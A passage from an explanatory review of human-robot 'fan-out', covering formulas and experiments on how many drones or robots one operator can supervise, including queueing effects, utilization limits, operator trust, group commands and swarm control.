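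More than twenty years later, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to drones that inspect buildings. Xu and colleagues timed the interactions and calculated fan-out, whereas Olsen and Wood had observed fan-out and worked back to the interaction effort.

FleetScape is an interface for supervising a fleet of drones through a mixed-reality headset. The operator sees a miniature three-dimensional model of the city with the drones flying in it, a flat map and a list of alerts. The drones on their own choose building surfaces, fly to them and photograph them, and they return to recharge when their batteries run low. In the study, both the city and the drones were simulated.

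The operator has three main reasons to interact with a drone. A recharged drone needs a command to take off again, a drone that loses its GPS position or gets too close to an obstacle needs manual control, and the operator may also want to send a drone to a different surface. The researchers took the interaction times from preliminary trials and estimated from the design of the study how often each kind would occur:

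| Interaction | Time needed | How often per drone | Attention per drone per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff after charging | 5 s | every 526 s | 34 s |
| Rerouting | 50.9 s | every 1,050 s | 175 s |
| Manual control | 38.1 s | every 1,050 s | 131 s |

Takeoffs are twice as common as either of the other interactions, so they count twice as much in the average, which is 24.8 seconds. Across all three kinds, each drone needs an interaction every 263 seconds, and 263 ÷ 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6. The last column gives the same result, since each drone takes about 340 seconds of attention per hour and 3,600 ÷ 340 is also about 10.6.

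Xu and colleagues call the 263 seconds activity time, but define it as the average interval between required interactions. This interval includes time that a drone spends charging, whereas Olsen and Wood's activity time covers only the period in which a robot makes progress. The 10.6 is therefore the number of drones an operator can look after, and fewer will be in the air at any moment. The interval also includes the interaction itself, so adding one, as in the formula with neglect time, would count a drone twice.

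The table also shows which assumptions matter most. Rerouting accounts for more than half of the operator's attention, but it is largely optional, because a drone that nobody reroutes goes on to the nearest unfinished surface. If the operator never rerouted a drone, the calculated fan-out would be 21.8, but the inspection would be less efficient. The researchers also assumed that the operator needs a flat five seconds to grasp the situation before a takeoff or a manual intervention. If this took 15 seconds, the fan-out would be 8.1.

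### Five, ten and fifteen drones

Xu and colleagues then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, chosen to fall on either side of their estimate. By their figures, five drones would keep an operator busy 47% of the time and ten would do so 94% of the time. Fifteen would require 141% of the operator's time, so the operator would have to leave some tasks undone.

Six experienced pilots took part, five of them licensed. Each flew all three fleet sizes, in varying order, for seven minutes at a time. They had to keep the drones safe and cover as many of the 532 inspection points on five buildings as possible. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked about the mission's progress and the drones' state, such as how many had stopped and why. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 as a measure of situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what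 it means and what will happen next. The pilots also rated their own workload on a ten-point scale.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' state | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Each drone's inspection output hardly changed between fleets of 5 and 10, but the pilots' knowledge of which drones were in trouble had already dropped sharply at a fleet size just below the calculated fan-out. An observer who looked only at inspection output would miss this drop and conclude that one pilot can handle ten drones. The formula counts time spent on interactions but not time spent monitoring drones that do not need help yet.

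Output per drone fell more clearly with 15 drones, but this is weak evidence that the pilots were overloaded. The buildings had only 532 points to inspect, and the drones covered about 480 of them. Even a perfect operator could not have averaged more than 35.5 points per drone. The limited number of points therefore explains at least part of the decline, and finding the plateau would require a larger set of buildings.

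With five drones, the pilots also intervened more often and tried to improve the routes, while with 15 they relied more on the autopilot and mostly responded to alerts. One pilot explained that a large fleet left capacity only for keeping the drones safe, not for optimizing the inspection. Optimizing is the optional part of the workload in the calculation, and dropping it is one way to run more drones than the formula allows. Another pilot avoided the problem by placing waypoints before takeoff.

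Participants disagreed about the best fleet size. Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for actual flights, while others preferred ten as a balance between coverage and effort. Two amateurs, one of them from the preliminary trials, liked 15 because it covered the most ground. The main study had six participants, whose results varied widely, so the averages can show a tendency but not an exact limit.

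Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound because it uses times from a simulation with reliable autonomy. With real drones, delayed signals, poor video and position errors would make interactions longer, and pilots would probably take more care with aircraft that can crash. The drones would also need help more often. The researchers therefore treat 5 to 10 drones as the practical range, and only for routine, carefully planned inspections, since they did not study emergencies, military missions or unfamiliar surroundings. Fairly modest changes would bring the estimate close to the bottom of that range. If interactions took 50% longer and the intervals between them shrank by 25%, the same formula would give 5.3 drones.

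## Correcting the number for waiting and overload

The basic formula treats neglect and interaction times as fixed, so no two robots need help at once. In practice the times vary, so sometimes a robot has to wait while the operator helps another, and sometimes all the robots are running and the operator is idle. A team as large as the formula allows needs all of the operator's time, so the operator can't make up for being idle.

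### Adding the wait to the formula

People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so problems from several vehicles form a queue. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this delay to the formula, along with the delay that arises when an operator does not notice that a vehicle needs help:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + wait time) + 1

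wait time = time in the queue + time lost through poor situation awareness

Suppose the robots in the opening example wait ten seconds on average before they get attention. The result drops from 4 to 60/(20 + 10) + 1 = 3. The three times can be averages per interaction or session totals, as long as all three are the same kind.

A robot waits in the queue when the operator is busy with another one. It also waits when the operator hasn't noticed its problem, even if the operator is free, and this delay can last from seconds to minutes. Operators can miss problems when the workload is high, because they have little attention to spare, but also when it is low, because they get bored and stop watching closely.

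Interaction time already includes the time an operator spends working out what is wrong, so Cummings and Mitchell do not count that again as waiting. It also includes the time the operator needs to reorient after switching from another drone. They could not measure this separately because their software recorded when the operator clicked on a drone, but not when the operator had understood its situation.

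### Four strike drones and a 30-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell tested the revised formula with a simulated attack on enemy air defenses. Twelve people each supervised four drones, which took off with routes and targets already assigned. Each operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, keep the drones out of threat areas and, in most versions, order them to arm and fire. Nine of the twelve were active-duty officers or in officer training, and nine had some pilot experience, but none had operated a military drone.

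Each person used one of four levels of automation:

- **Table:** the operator read the drones' schedules from a table of times.
- **Timeline:** the same information appeared as colored bars, so conflicts were easier to see.
- **Advice:** the software also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested changes to the schedule.
- **Veto:** the drones armed and fired on their own once they met preset conditions, unless the operator stopped them within 30 seconds.

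After at least 90 minutes of training, every participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so its wait times in seconds do not apply to a real mission.

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds because of unnoticed problems, with standard deviations of 43 and 240 seconds. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. If delay includes the time operators spent working on a drone's problem, unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

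In the harder session, including waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. If the basic formula predicts 13 drones, these cuts reduce the number to about 8 and 4, respectively. Waits need not be long to have this effect. With a neglect time of 240 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, an average wait of 13 seconds causes the smaller drop and an average wait of 53 seconds the larger.

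The advice was meant to spread out the workload, but it seems to have backfired. Operators who received it became absorbed in improving the schedule in their free moments and missed drones that needed help. Long queues formed late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan came due. The revised formula showed that these operators could not handle their four drones, but the basic formula did not.

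The 36% drop occurred with the veto, where queues should have been shortest because the drones no longer had to wait for an order to fire. The remaining waits presumably came from other work, such as rerouting. If the operator overlooks a chance to veto, the drone fires on schedule and no wait time is added. The calculated capacity is therefore the same whether the operator checked the strike or missed it.

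Only three people used each level, so one unusually slow or attentive person could have changed a level's result a lot. The waits from unnoticed problems also did not differ significantly between the levels overall, so the evidence for ranking the four levels is weak. The evidence that unnoticed problems cost more time than queues is stronger, because it comes from all twelve people and the result held in both sessions.

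### Why the revised formula can give too low a number

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared the revised formula's predictions with people's actual performance. Twelve people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. Before a robot could pick up an object, the person had to find a given US city on a map, a task that stood in for examining sensor images. After eight minutes, the maze blew up, destroying any robots still inside.

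The number of objects collected leveled off at six robots, but people with six or eight robots lost more of them in the explosion than people with two or four. Crandall and Cummings therefore put the observed fan-out at between four and six.

The basic formula gave higher estimates when the measurements came from larger robot teams, and its estimates were in the right range only with data from teams of six or eight. Operators with few robots had time to keep adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect times. The revised formula gave similar estimates for every team size because longer waits in the larger teams offset the longer neglect times, but all of these estimates were too low.

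One likely reason is that the formula counts some of the operator's time twice. While robot B waits in the queue, the operator is working on robot A. Those seconds are already part of A's interaction time, and the formula adds them again as B's wait. It does not double-count the time when a problem goes unnoticed, because in the 2008 experiment Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was not doing anything else.

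### A queue of drones

The revised formula also needs a measured wait time, but queueing theory can predict the wait from the neglect and interaction times, at least for an operator who notices every request immediately. Engineers use the same calculation for a mechanic who looks after several machines.

Suppose one operator serves N identical drones in the order they request help. On average, each drone runs alone for 240 seconds and each interaction takes 20 seconds. Both times follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. A drone that has run for five minutes is no more likely to stop in the next second than one the operator has just left. The basic formula gives 240/20 + 1 = 13 drones.

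The first step is to find how often the operator is free. With six drones all running, a request arrives every 40 seconds on average, since 240/6 = 40. When one drone needs help, the operator finishes with it after 20 seconds on average. In the long run, the system must move from "no drone needs help" to "one drone needs help" as often as it moves back. The second state therefore takes up 20/40, or half, as much time as the first. The same reasoning applies to every further drone. If P(k) is the share of time during which k drones need help, then:

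P(k + 1) = P(k) × (N − k) × IT ÷ NT

For six drones, the shares of time with zero to six drones needing help are in the proportions 1, 0.5, 0.208, 0.069, 0.017, 0.003 and 0.0002. These add up to 1.798, so the operator is free 1/1.798 = 55.6% of the time and busy the other 44.4%, which is the utilization.

The average wait can be calculated from the operator's utilization. An operator who is busy 44.4% of the time finishes one 20-second interaction about every 45 seconds, so each of the six drones gets a turn every 270.3 seconds on average. Each drone runs for 240 of those seconds and spends 20 with the operator, so it waits an average of 10.3 seconds.

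| Drones | Utilization | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 s | Drones running on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44% | 10.3 s | 13% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 70% | 26.5 s | 33% | 8.4 |
| 13 | 85% | 47.7 s | 53% | 10.1 |

If the times were fixed, 13 drones could take turns without any waiting. With random times, the operator is free 15% of the time, but the average request still waits 48 seconds because many requests arrive while the operator is busy with another drone.

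The table also shows how often a 30-second veto window would close before the operator looked at the request. If every request opened a window and the operator answered in order, this would happen to a third of requests with ten drones and more than half with 13.

With these waits, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a fan-out of 8.9 using the wait for 6 drones, 6.2 using the wait for 10 and 4.5 using the wait for 13. Anyone using the revised formula should therefore measure the wait in a team about as large as the result. In this example, the formula allows a team of seven, whose own wait gives a fan-out of 8.2, but falls just short of allowing a team of eight, whose wait gives 7.5.

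The calculation assumes that the drones' requests are independent. If something causes several drones to need help at once, the waits will be longer at the same average workload.

### When fan-out is a lower bound

An operator does not have to answer requests in the order they arrive. Suppose two robots stop at the same time, and one needs 10 minutes of help and the other 5. Taking the longer job first leaves the robots out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, 25 in total. Taking the shorter job first reduces the total to 5 + 15 = 20 minutes.

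Mau and Dolan built their scheduling rule on this principle. The rule also lets the operator abandon a job when a much shorter one comes in. Because the operator may have to restart the abandoned job from the beginning, switching is worthwhile only if the new job's length plus twice the time since the first request is less than the first job's length.

Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concluded that one person can always manage at least as many robots as the fan-out. Mau and Dolan (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, likewise call fan-out a lower bound for any practical situation. This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, who consider even their reduced number an upper limit.

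Part of the explanation is how one counts the robots. In Mau and Dolan's earlier simulations, each of 25 robots asked for help once, at a random moment within a neglect time of 180 units. The researchers then counted how many robots the operator had finished helping by the end of that period:

| Interaction times | NT ÷ IT | First come, first served | Mau and Dolan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All close to 15 | 12 | 10.88 | 11.55 |
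| 5, 25 or 45 | 7.2 | 6.60 | 11.06 |
| 5, 45 or 85 | 4 | 3.65 | 8.40 |
| 5, 85 or 165 | 2.1 | 1.78 | 6.51 |

When the operator served robots in order of arrival, the count was always lower than NT ÷ IT. The count was much higher under Mau and Dolan's rule, but only when some interactions were far longer than others. With 25 robots asking for help, the operator had plenty of short jobs to do first. In that case, the operator helped 6.5 robots on average, and the other 18 or so had asked for help but not yet received all of it.

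This way of counting makes sense if every robot's work is equally valuable. It does not show that one person can keep a whole team above its performance threshold, because robots with long jobs may wait a very long time. The rule also treats all jobs as equally important and requires a good estimate of how long each will take. A drone operator's review may take a long time because the target is hard to identify, and the rule would postpone that review.

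Mau's thesis offers another reason to enlarge a team, which is to get more work from the robots without using more human time. By this criterion, fan-out can be a lower bound even if the operator answers requests in order. In the queue example, a fourteenth drone raises the average number running from 10.1 to 10.6, because the operator still has some free time. Adding drones until another one contributes nothing would therefore take the team beyond 13, whereas keeping the average wait for help within ten seconds limits it to about six.

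### The 70% limit

Many designers set a limit on utilization instead of calculating waits. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The idea goes back at least to a 1978 queueing study of air traffic control, in which Schmidt found that the average delay rose rapidly as controllers' utilization went from 65% to 75%.

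In the queue example, ten drones keep the operator busy 70% of the time. Each additional drone lengthens the average wait by about 4 seconds between 6 and 10 drones, and by about 7 seconds between 10 and 13. Because this increase is gradual, the queue alone doesn't justify a limit of exactly 70%. A drone that can safely circle for five minutes could tolerate a busier operator, while one that is about to lose sight of a vehicle may need a much less busy one.

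Applying the 70% utilization limit to the inspection drones in Xu and colleagues' study would lower the estimate from 10.6 drones to 7.4. Their pilots knew much less about the drones' state at a calculated utilization of 94% than at 47%. That result is consistent with a 70% limit, but it would fit a limit of 60% or 80% equally well.

Like the basic formula, utilization leaves out the effort of watching robots that do not need help. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* studied this effort separately. Its 24 participants monitored three to nine simulated automated vehicles and did not have to interact with them. Coventry University, where the researchers work, reports that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. If utilization counts only interactions, it was zero throughout the experiment, however many vehicles a person watched.

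Low utilization doesn't guarantee short waits either. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on difficult tasks such as inserting a test tube. One program attempts the task and another undoes it so that the arm can try again. When the second program fails, a person has to put the objects back. On the test tube task, one arm practiced for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. For ten arms sharing one operator, this gives a utilization of 10 × 42/1,365 = 30.8%. The other three tasks gave between 8.5% and 23.6%.

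These figures are well below 70%, but Qiao and colleagues, who measured only single robots, state that such averages do not bound how many alerts occur at once or how long the waits are. They suggest staggering the robots' practice so that fewer ask for help at once, and pausing only the robot that is waiting, but they did not test how much these changes would help.

In the queue example, if both the neglect time and the interaction time were ten times as long, ten drones would still keep the operator busy 70% of the time, but the average wait would rise from 26.5 seconds to 265. Anyone who reports utilization should therefore also report how long a typical interaction takes and how long the robot can wait for it.

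### Attention that worsens with load

The queue calculation assumes the operator is equally alert at every workload. It is also hard to solve by hand if drones have different priorities or the operator picks them in an unpredictable order. Researchers use discrete-event simulation for such cases, in which a computer moves from one event to the next, such as a drone requesting help or the operator finishing an interaction. It draws the time until each event from measured data and records how long every drone waits. Repeating the simulation thousands of times shows the average wait and how much waits vary.

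Crandall and Cummings built a simulation of this kind for their maze. They used sessions with a single team size to model how well robots performed with and without attention, which robot people chose to help, and how long they took to choose. They then simulated each of the other team sizes 10,000 times. The predictions followed the observed trend but were slightly pessimistic, and those based on sessions with two robots were least accurate for large teams. People behaved differently with more robots; for example, they were less likely to choose the robot that the researchers' model identified as the best one to help.

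*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) simulates an operator whose attention changes with workload. In the experiment, 74 people supervised a mix of simulated vehicles. The busier people were, the longer poorly directed attention kept the vehicles waiting. Adding this relationship to the simulation made it reproduce the experiment more accurately and improved its predictions for teams with other combinations of vehicles.

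These waits can distort utilization. Suppose the operator in the ten-drone queue example takes 30 seconds to notice each request. The average wait roughly doubles, from 26.5 seconds to 52, but utilization falls from 70% to 64% because a drone that is stuck and unnoticed makes no further requests. Someone who looked only at utilization might conclude that this operator could handle another drone.

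A simulation can avoid this mistake by tracking the waits directly, but it needs data on how quickly people notice problems at different workloads. The relationship Donmez and colleagues measured is specific to their interface and participants. With better alerts, delays in noticing problems might increase much less as workload rises.

### Predicting overload as it happens

All these methods estimate a team size in advance. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) instead uses the ideas behind fan-out to predict when an operator is about to miss something. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a warning system for people who steer simulated drones around hazard areas. An eye tracker records where the operator is looking, and the software warns the operator when it predicts that a drone will fly into a hazard. The warnings halved the rate of damage.

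Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, explain how the system replaces the terms of the revised formula with things it can measure during a mission:

| Term in the formula | What the system measures |
|---|---|
| Neglect time | Time from when a drone's path first crosses a hazard until the drone would reach it |
| Wait because of poor attention | Time the operator takes to look at the objects involved |
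| Wait in the queue | Number of times the operator looks at unrelated objects |

Every half second, the software combines these into a probability that the drone will suffer damage. If the probability is high enough, the hazard flashes.

Gartenberg and colleagues tested the warnings on students who each supervised five drones. When a drone reached its target, the student had to search photographs for objects and could not steer any drone during the search. In the first experiment, with data from 22 students, drones were damaged 1.9 times on average when the correct hazard flashed and 4.0 times when a random one did. An inaccurate warning system may therefore lose much of the benefit.

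The second experiment, with data from 45 students, compared the eye-tracking system with a much simpler one that made a hazard flash as soon as a drone's path crossed it. On average, the simple warning came 41 seconds before the drone would reach the hazard, and the eye-tracking system's came 27 seconds before. Drones suffered damage 2.7 times with the simple warning and 3.8 times with the eye tracker, a difference that was not statistically significant. So this comparison gives no evidence that predicting overload works better than warning people early about every threat.

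The two systems led to different mistakes. With the early warning, people more often saw the problem, turned to something else and came back too late, while with the later one they tended to miss the problem. An early warning may just give an operator with a long queue another task to remember. With more than five drones, the simple system would also produce more warnings.

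## Allowing for the operator's trust and for commands to groups

In the warning experiments, some operators came back to a problem too late, and their drones flew into hazards. Other operators come back too early and spend time on robots that don't need help. Both mistakes depend on how long the operator believes a robot can manage alone, and none of the formulas so far includes that belief.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, account for the operator's trust by splitting neglect time into two parts. The first, self-sufficient time, is how long a robot can keep working without help. The second is the operator's estimate of that time, which affects when they return to the robot. Measuring neglect time by watching people at work mixes the two, as Olsen and Wood found when their cautious operators stepped in before the robots got stuck.

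The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, which is the most robots an operator could keep working under ideal conditions. The actual fan-out is the number the operator does keep working. It falls further below the potential as the gap widens between the operator's estimate of the robot's ability and its true ability.

### Checking too early and too late

A simplified calculation, which is not the published model, shows why a wrong estimate costs robots in both directions. Call a robot's self-sufficient time plus one interaction its possible round, and the operator's estimate plus one interaction the believed round. If the robot also works during the interaction, then:

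potential fan-out = possible round ÷ IT

actual fan-out = potential fan-out × shorter round ÷ longer round

The robot that runs for 60 seconds alone and needs 20 seconds of attention has a possible round of 80 seconds, so its potential fan-out is 80 / 20, or four.

Suppose an operator believes the robot will last only 30 seconds and always returns by then. The operator therefore works in rounds of 50 seconds, which leave time for 2.5 interactions of 20 seconds, so the actual fan-out is 4 × 50/80 = 2.5. Any further robots stand idle while the operator attends to ones that are still working. If the operator instead only glances at each robot for five seconds halfway through its run, each robot takes up 25 seconds in every 80, and the fan-out is 3.2.

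Now suppose the operator has four robots and believes each will last 90 seconds. Each robot works for 80 seconds and then stands still for 30 until the operator returns. On average, 4 × 80/110 = 2.9 robots are working, and the operator has 30 seconds to spare in every round because they think no robot needs attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's terms, the robots are waiting because of poor situation awareness. More robots would fill the operator's spare time, but the average number working would never rise above four.

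The basic formula with the robot's own time gives a fan-out of four for both operators, which is too high. Using the time the second operator actually leaves each robot alone, 90 seconds, gives 5.5, which is even further off.

Better autonomy may therefore bring no benefit at first. If new software doubles the time a robot can work unattended to 120 seconds, the potential fan-out rises from four to seven, but an operator who keeps coming back after 60 seconds still manages only four. To benefit, the operator needs experience with the new software or a display that shows how long each robot can be expected to last.

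*Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes an older measure that accounts for trust by adding "indirect" interaction time, the attention that a distrustful operator keeps giving a robot after sending it off to work. The measure therefore includes the attention used in checking too early. But an operator who trusts a robot too much gives it less attention, so measuring attention alone can make excessive trust look like efficiency.

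### The escape-room experiments

To test the new model, researchers have to know what operators believe as well as what they do. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game that records both. The game is based on escape rooms, in which a team has to find clues and keys to escape before time runs out.

In the first version, the player sends simulated robots across a map to fetch keys and open locks, which reveal more keys. The player can instruct only one robot at a time, and during each interaction they estimate how long that robot will work on its own. When they return to the overview, they see countdown timers and paths projected from their estimates instead of the robots' real positions, so they can't keep watching a robot they have left.

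The robots move in straight lines at a set speed, so the computer can calculate exactly how long each could have kept going. Like Olsen and Wood, the researchers measure the fan-out the player achieves by counting the active robots. They do this once a second.

*Fan-Out Revisited*, which probably used this version, compared the new model with the two most common fan-out models. Both older models overestimated how many robots people kept active, as Perkins and colleagues had predicted. The new model was more accurate.

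The second version of the game is less predictable. Players can give a robot a list of tasks, such as searching a room for a key of a certain color and taking it to a door. The robots have to find their way around walls and through traffic that the player doesn't control, and sometimes they block one another until the player intervenes. In some trials, the robots send messages, such as when they have run out of tasks or are changing their route.

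Because of the traffic, the computer can no longer calculate the self-sufficient time exactly. Instead, it estimates this time by adding the time a robot worked before the player stepped in to the time the robot would have needed to finish its planned route. If traffic often forces robots to change their routes, the estimate needs a correction.

Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*, again found the new model more accurate than the two older ones, this time in a new test environment with this kind of uncertainty. They also found that the new model still has an upper limit after a correction for measurement error, while the older models have none. A limit matters because, in the example above, the basic formula gives a higher fan-out the longer the late operator stays away, even though the extra time only leaves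 more robots standing still.

In the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) reports three successive experiments in which the new model predicted fan-out significantly better than the older ones. Perkins concludes that fan-out depends on how well the operator's attention matches the robots' abilities, not on autonomy alone.

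The direction of these results is plausible, but as with Olsen and Wood's counts, a robot on a pointless errand still raises the player's fan-out. Asking players for an estimate each time may also make them think harder about what they are estimating than a drone operator would. The researchers tested their own model in games they had designed, so others still need to test it, preferably with real vehicles.

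### When one command covers many drones

Even an operator with perfect estimates can't exceed the potential fan-out as long as every robot needs its own interaction. Commanding several robots at once gets around this limit.

Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. They borrow the idea and the notation from computer science, where O(n) describes a program whose running time grows in proportion to the size of its input, n. The drone examples in this table are theirs, but the times are invented. They assume 20 seconds per command and, for the attack, another 5 seconds to check each pair of routes against each other:

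| Operator's effort | Example | 4 drones | 40 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, O(1) | Drawing one search area for the whole group | 20 s | 20 s |
| Proportional, O(n) | Setting waypoints for each drone | 80 s | 800 s |
| Faster than proportional, O(>n) | Coordinating waypoints for a synchronized attack | 110 s | 4,700 s |

The attack becomes so much work because 4 drones form 6 pairs, while 40 form 780. In practice an operator wouldn't check every pair, but changing one drone's route may still require changing several others.

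Fan-out describes cases where the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* associates it with independent robots that take turns receiving attention. If effort stays constant as robots are added, the ratio of times used to calculate fan-out no longer gives a meaningful limit. Olsen and Wood's simulations reached a plateau at about eight robots, whereas *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) found no plateau for some tasks with large swarms of simple robots.

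Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, found that one person could direct more than 100 real and virtual vehicles in a 2021 DARPA field exercise, using group commands and prepared mission plans. However, the two people who took turns as commander had helped develop the system, and a crew looked after the vehicles. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates were above it.

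Most missions combine several kinds of effort. An operator can send 40 drones to search an area with one command, but Sycara and Lewis count approving targets as proportional work. If the drones report 40 possible targets, the operator has 40 reviews to do, unless one approval covers several attacking drones. The number of drones an operator can launch is therefore a poor guide to how many alerts they can handle.

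*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* suggests dividing the work among people along the same lines. A commander gives orders to the whole team, operators deal with individual robots, and coordinators manage robots that depend on one another. Proportional work is the easiest to share, since two operators can each take half of the independent robots. Two people sharing control of a synchronized attack would also have to coordinate with each other.

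### Measuring the cost of coordination

If robots depend on one another, neglect time can overstate how free the operator is. Suppose two robots are pushing a box, one at the left corner and one at the right. After the operator has corrected the left robot, it could drive on for 60 seconds, but the box will turn sideways unless the operator soon corrects the right one as well.

An extension of the neglect tolerance model accounts for this with a quantity called occupied time. It is the part of one robot's neglect time that the operator has to spend on other robots to keep them in step with it. Coordination demand is the resulting share:

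coordination demand = occupied time ÷ neglect time

If the operator spends 15 of the left robot's 60 seconds on the right robot, the coordination demand is 0.25 and 45 seconds remain free. A value of 0 means the robots are independent, and a value of 1 means coordination takes up all the time that autonomy would otherwise free.

Researchers tested the measure by having 14 people push a simulated box along a hallway with two robots. The secondary task was a matching exercise. When participants steered the robots directly with on-screen controls, nobody managed any matching, so the coordination demand was 1. With waypoints, both robots could move at once and participants had some spare time.

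The experimenters also replaced one of the two identical robots with a less capable model. The remaining robot's coordination demand rose significantly, although that robot hadn't changed. Measuring neglect time on a single robot can't reveal this effect, which is a problem for anyone planning a mixed fleet. Not every participant showed the increase. One had a coordination demand of 0.23 with the identical robots and 0.22 with the mixed pair, which the researchers took as a sign of inefficient control.

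In a second experiment, 19 people searched damaged buildings for victims with six simulated robots. Three of the robots were explorers, which drew the map with laser scanners, and three were inspectors, which had cameras. Participants could mark a victim only inside the mapped area, so the inspectors had to stay near places an explorer had scanned. When the explorers followed the inspectors automatically, the inspectors' coordination demand fell significantly and participants spent less time controlling the robots. Participants also found slightly more victims, but this difference could have been due to chance.

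However, coordination demand is a poor predictor of mission performance. Giving the explorers a scanner with a range of 20 meters instead of 5 increased their coordination demand, yet participants explored more of the building and found more victims. They seem to have used the longer range to plan longer routes, which took more time. Coordination demand also had no clear relationship with the number of victims found, probably because choosing where to search mattered more.

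### Letting a swarm settle

In a swarm, each robot follows simple rules and reacts to its neighbors. The group's behavior takes time to emerge from these reactions, so an operator who gives a new command before the swarm has finished responding to the last one may make it perform worse.

Suppose an operator tells three drones to fly due north, but their compasses are unreliable. Drone A heads 40 degrees to the left of north, B 10 degrees to the right and C 60 degrees to the right. Every two seconds, each drone changes its heading to the average of its own and those of the neighbors it can sense. B senses both of the others, but A and C sense only B:

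| Time since command | A | B | C | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −40° | 10° | 60° | 100° |
| 2 s | −15° | 10° | 35° | 50° |
| 4 s | −2.5° | 10° | 22.5° | 25° |

The disagreement halves every two seconds, and the drones end up flying together about 10 degrees off course. If the operator tries to correct this after two seconds, each drone misreads the new command differently and the process starts again. Meanwhile, the drones may drift too far apart to sense one another, and then they can't agree on a heading.

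Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence." They had 21 people guide 40 simulated ground robots that worked in much the same way. The robots searched an open 100-by-100-meter area for 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it jointly, so it helped to keep the swarm together.

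Each person did the task without a delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be:

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

With a delay, operators waited to see the effect of each command before giving the next, and the swarm stayed significantly better connected. But the operators found fewer targets because their information was out of date. When the display compensated for this, they found about as many targets as without a delay, using roughly a third fewer commands. Many of the extra commands given without a delay therefore seem to have achieved little. This evidence is indirect, because Walker and colleagues didn't test people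 who had no delay but were told to wait.

Waiting to use a second command also involved a trade-off. The command told the robots to keep a certain distance from their neighbors, which held the swarm together and spread it out to cover more ground. But if people used it too soon, correcting the spacing made it harder for the robots to agree on a heading. Some people used it early and often, while others let the headings settle first, and both groups found similar numbers of targets.

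Sycara (2016) contrasts this with the usual assumption that a neglected system performs worse over time. A swarm's performance can improve during neglect before it declines, so the operator needs to know both the earliest useful time and the latest safe time to return. Returning too early to an independent robot mainly wastes the operator's time, but returning too early to a swarm can also undo its progress.

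### What the operator gives up

Perkins found in the dissertation that operators must command robots in groups to supervise large numbers of them, but that this makes individual robots harder to observe and direct. If a display shows 20 drones as one group searching an area, the operator may not notice that one drone has a dirty lens and is finding nothing. Even an operator who notices can't use the group command to send only that drone home.

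Swarms are especially hard to redirect because designers decide in advance how the robots will react to one another. In an experiment with 32 participants, Sycara and Lewis tested two ways of giving people more influence over robots that gathered information appearing at random places. Participants could either select some of the robots and change their behavior, or place beacons that affected any robots that came near. They did better when they could select robots. A simple program written for the task outperformed them in open surroundings, but people who could select robots outperformed the program in cluttered ones. The ability to direct part of a swarm is therefore most useful in surroundings that the designers' rules don't suit.

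A group command also has to specify what the robots do after carrying it out. Goodrich and colleagues had 11 people use three simulated robots to chase three others, with Tetris interrupting them at random. In one version, robots without orders wandered and followed any opponent they met. In a second version, participants could also send the whole team to a location, but the robots then stopped and waited for new orders. The robots spent less time near opponents in the second version, even though participants had an extra command. The disadvantage disappeared when the robots went back to choosing their own behavior after a team move.

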